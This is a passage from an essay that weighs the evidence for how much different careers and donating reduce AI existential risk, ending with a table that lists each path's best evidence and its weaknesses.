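Evidence on donations is better in one respect, because money is easy to count. Giving What We Can (GWWC) estimates that the average person who pledges 10% of their income gives $100,000 before retiring. It then reduces this to $15,000, because some gifts would have happened anyway, some go to less effective charities, and some arrive late. A fellowship that now reports 80 placements would report 12 if it discounted them as heavily. *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation* claims that the organization generated $16 million in value for effective charities at a cost of $2.3 million. This is another self-evaluation, and it covers gifts to all causes, so it doesn't show how much anyone's donation reduced existential risk.

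### The best evidence for each path

The table can't show which path reduces risk most, because none of this evidence includes a comparison group and each path has a different measure of success. Nobody seems to have published a similar evaluation of careers in biosecurity or nuclear risk. The evidence also tends to be better where results are easy to count, which doesn't mean the work is more valuable. Video views are easy to count, for example, unlike the mistakes that a good operations manager prevents.

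| Path | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Google's Gemini became much less willing to promote mass violence after FAR.AI's tests | Measurement before and after | Covers one behaviour of one model |
| Fieldbuilding | Eight of 101 AI Safety Camp participants plausibly changed direction | Outside check of publications | They might have changed direction anyway |
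| Operations and management | Employers' accounts of individual hires | Anonymous interviews | No figures on what the hires changed |
| Founding | SPAR grew fivefold after Kairos took it over | Growth before and after | Interest in AI safety was rising anyway |
| Communications | Robert Miles's average audience grew fivefold | Public viewing figures | Nobody knows what viewers did next |
| Strategy research | 80,000 Hours credited Forethought with influencing its ranking of problems | Report from a user of the research | The two organisations have close ties |
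| Grantmaking | At least 11 of 23 grants met or exceeded expectations | One outsider's quick review | No comparison with rejected applicants |
| Government and policy | New York's law is stricter than the Californian text the governor started from | Comparison of legal texts | Hard to credit any one person, and too early to see effects |
| Frontier AI companies | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests | News reports of one case | Public pressure may explain the decision |
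| Donating and earning to give | An average pledge produces about $15,000 in extra effective donations | Self-evaluation with discounts | Measures money, not lower risk |
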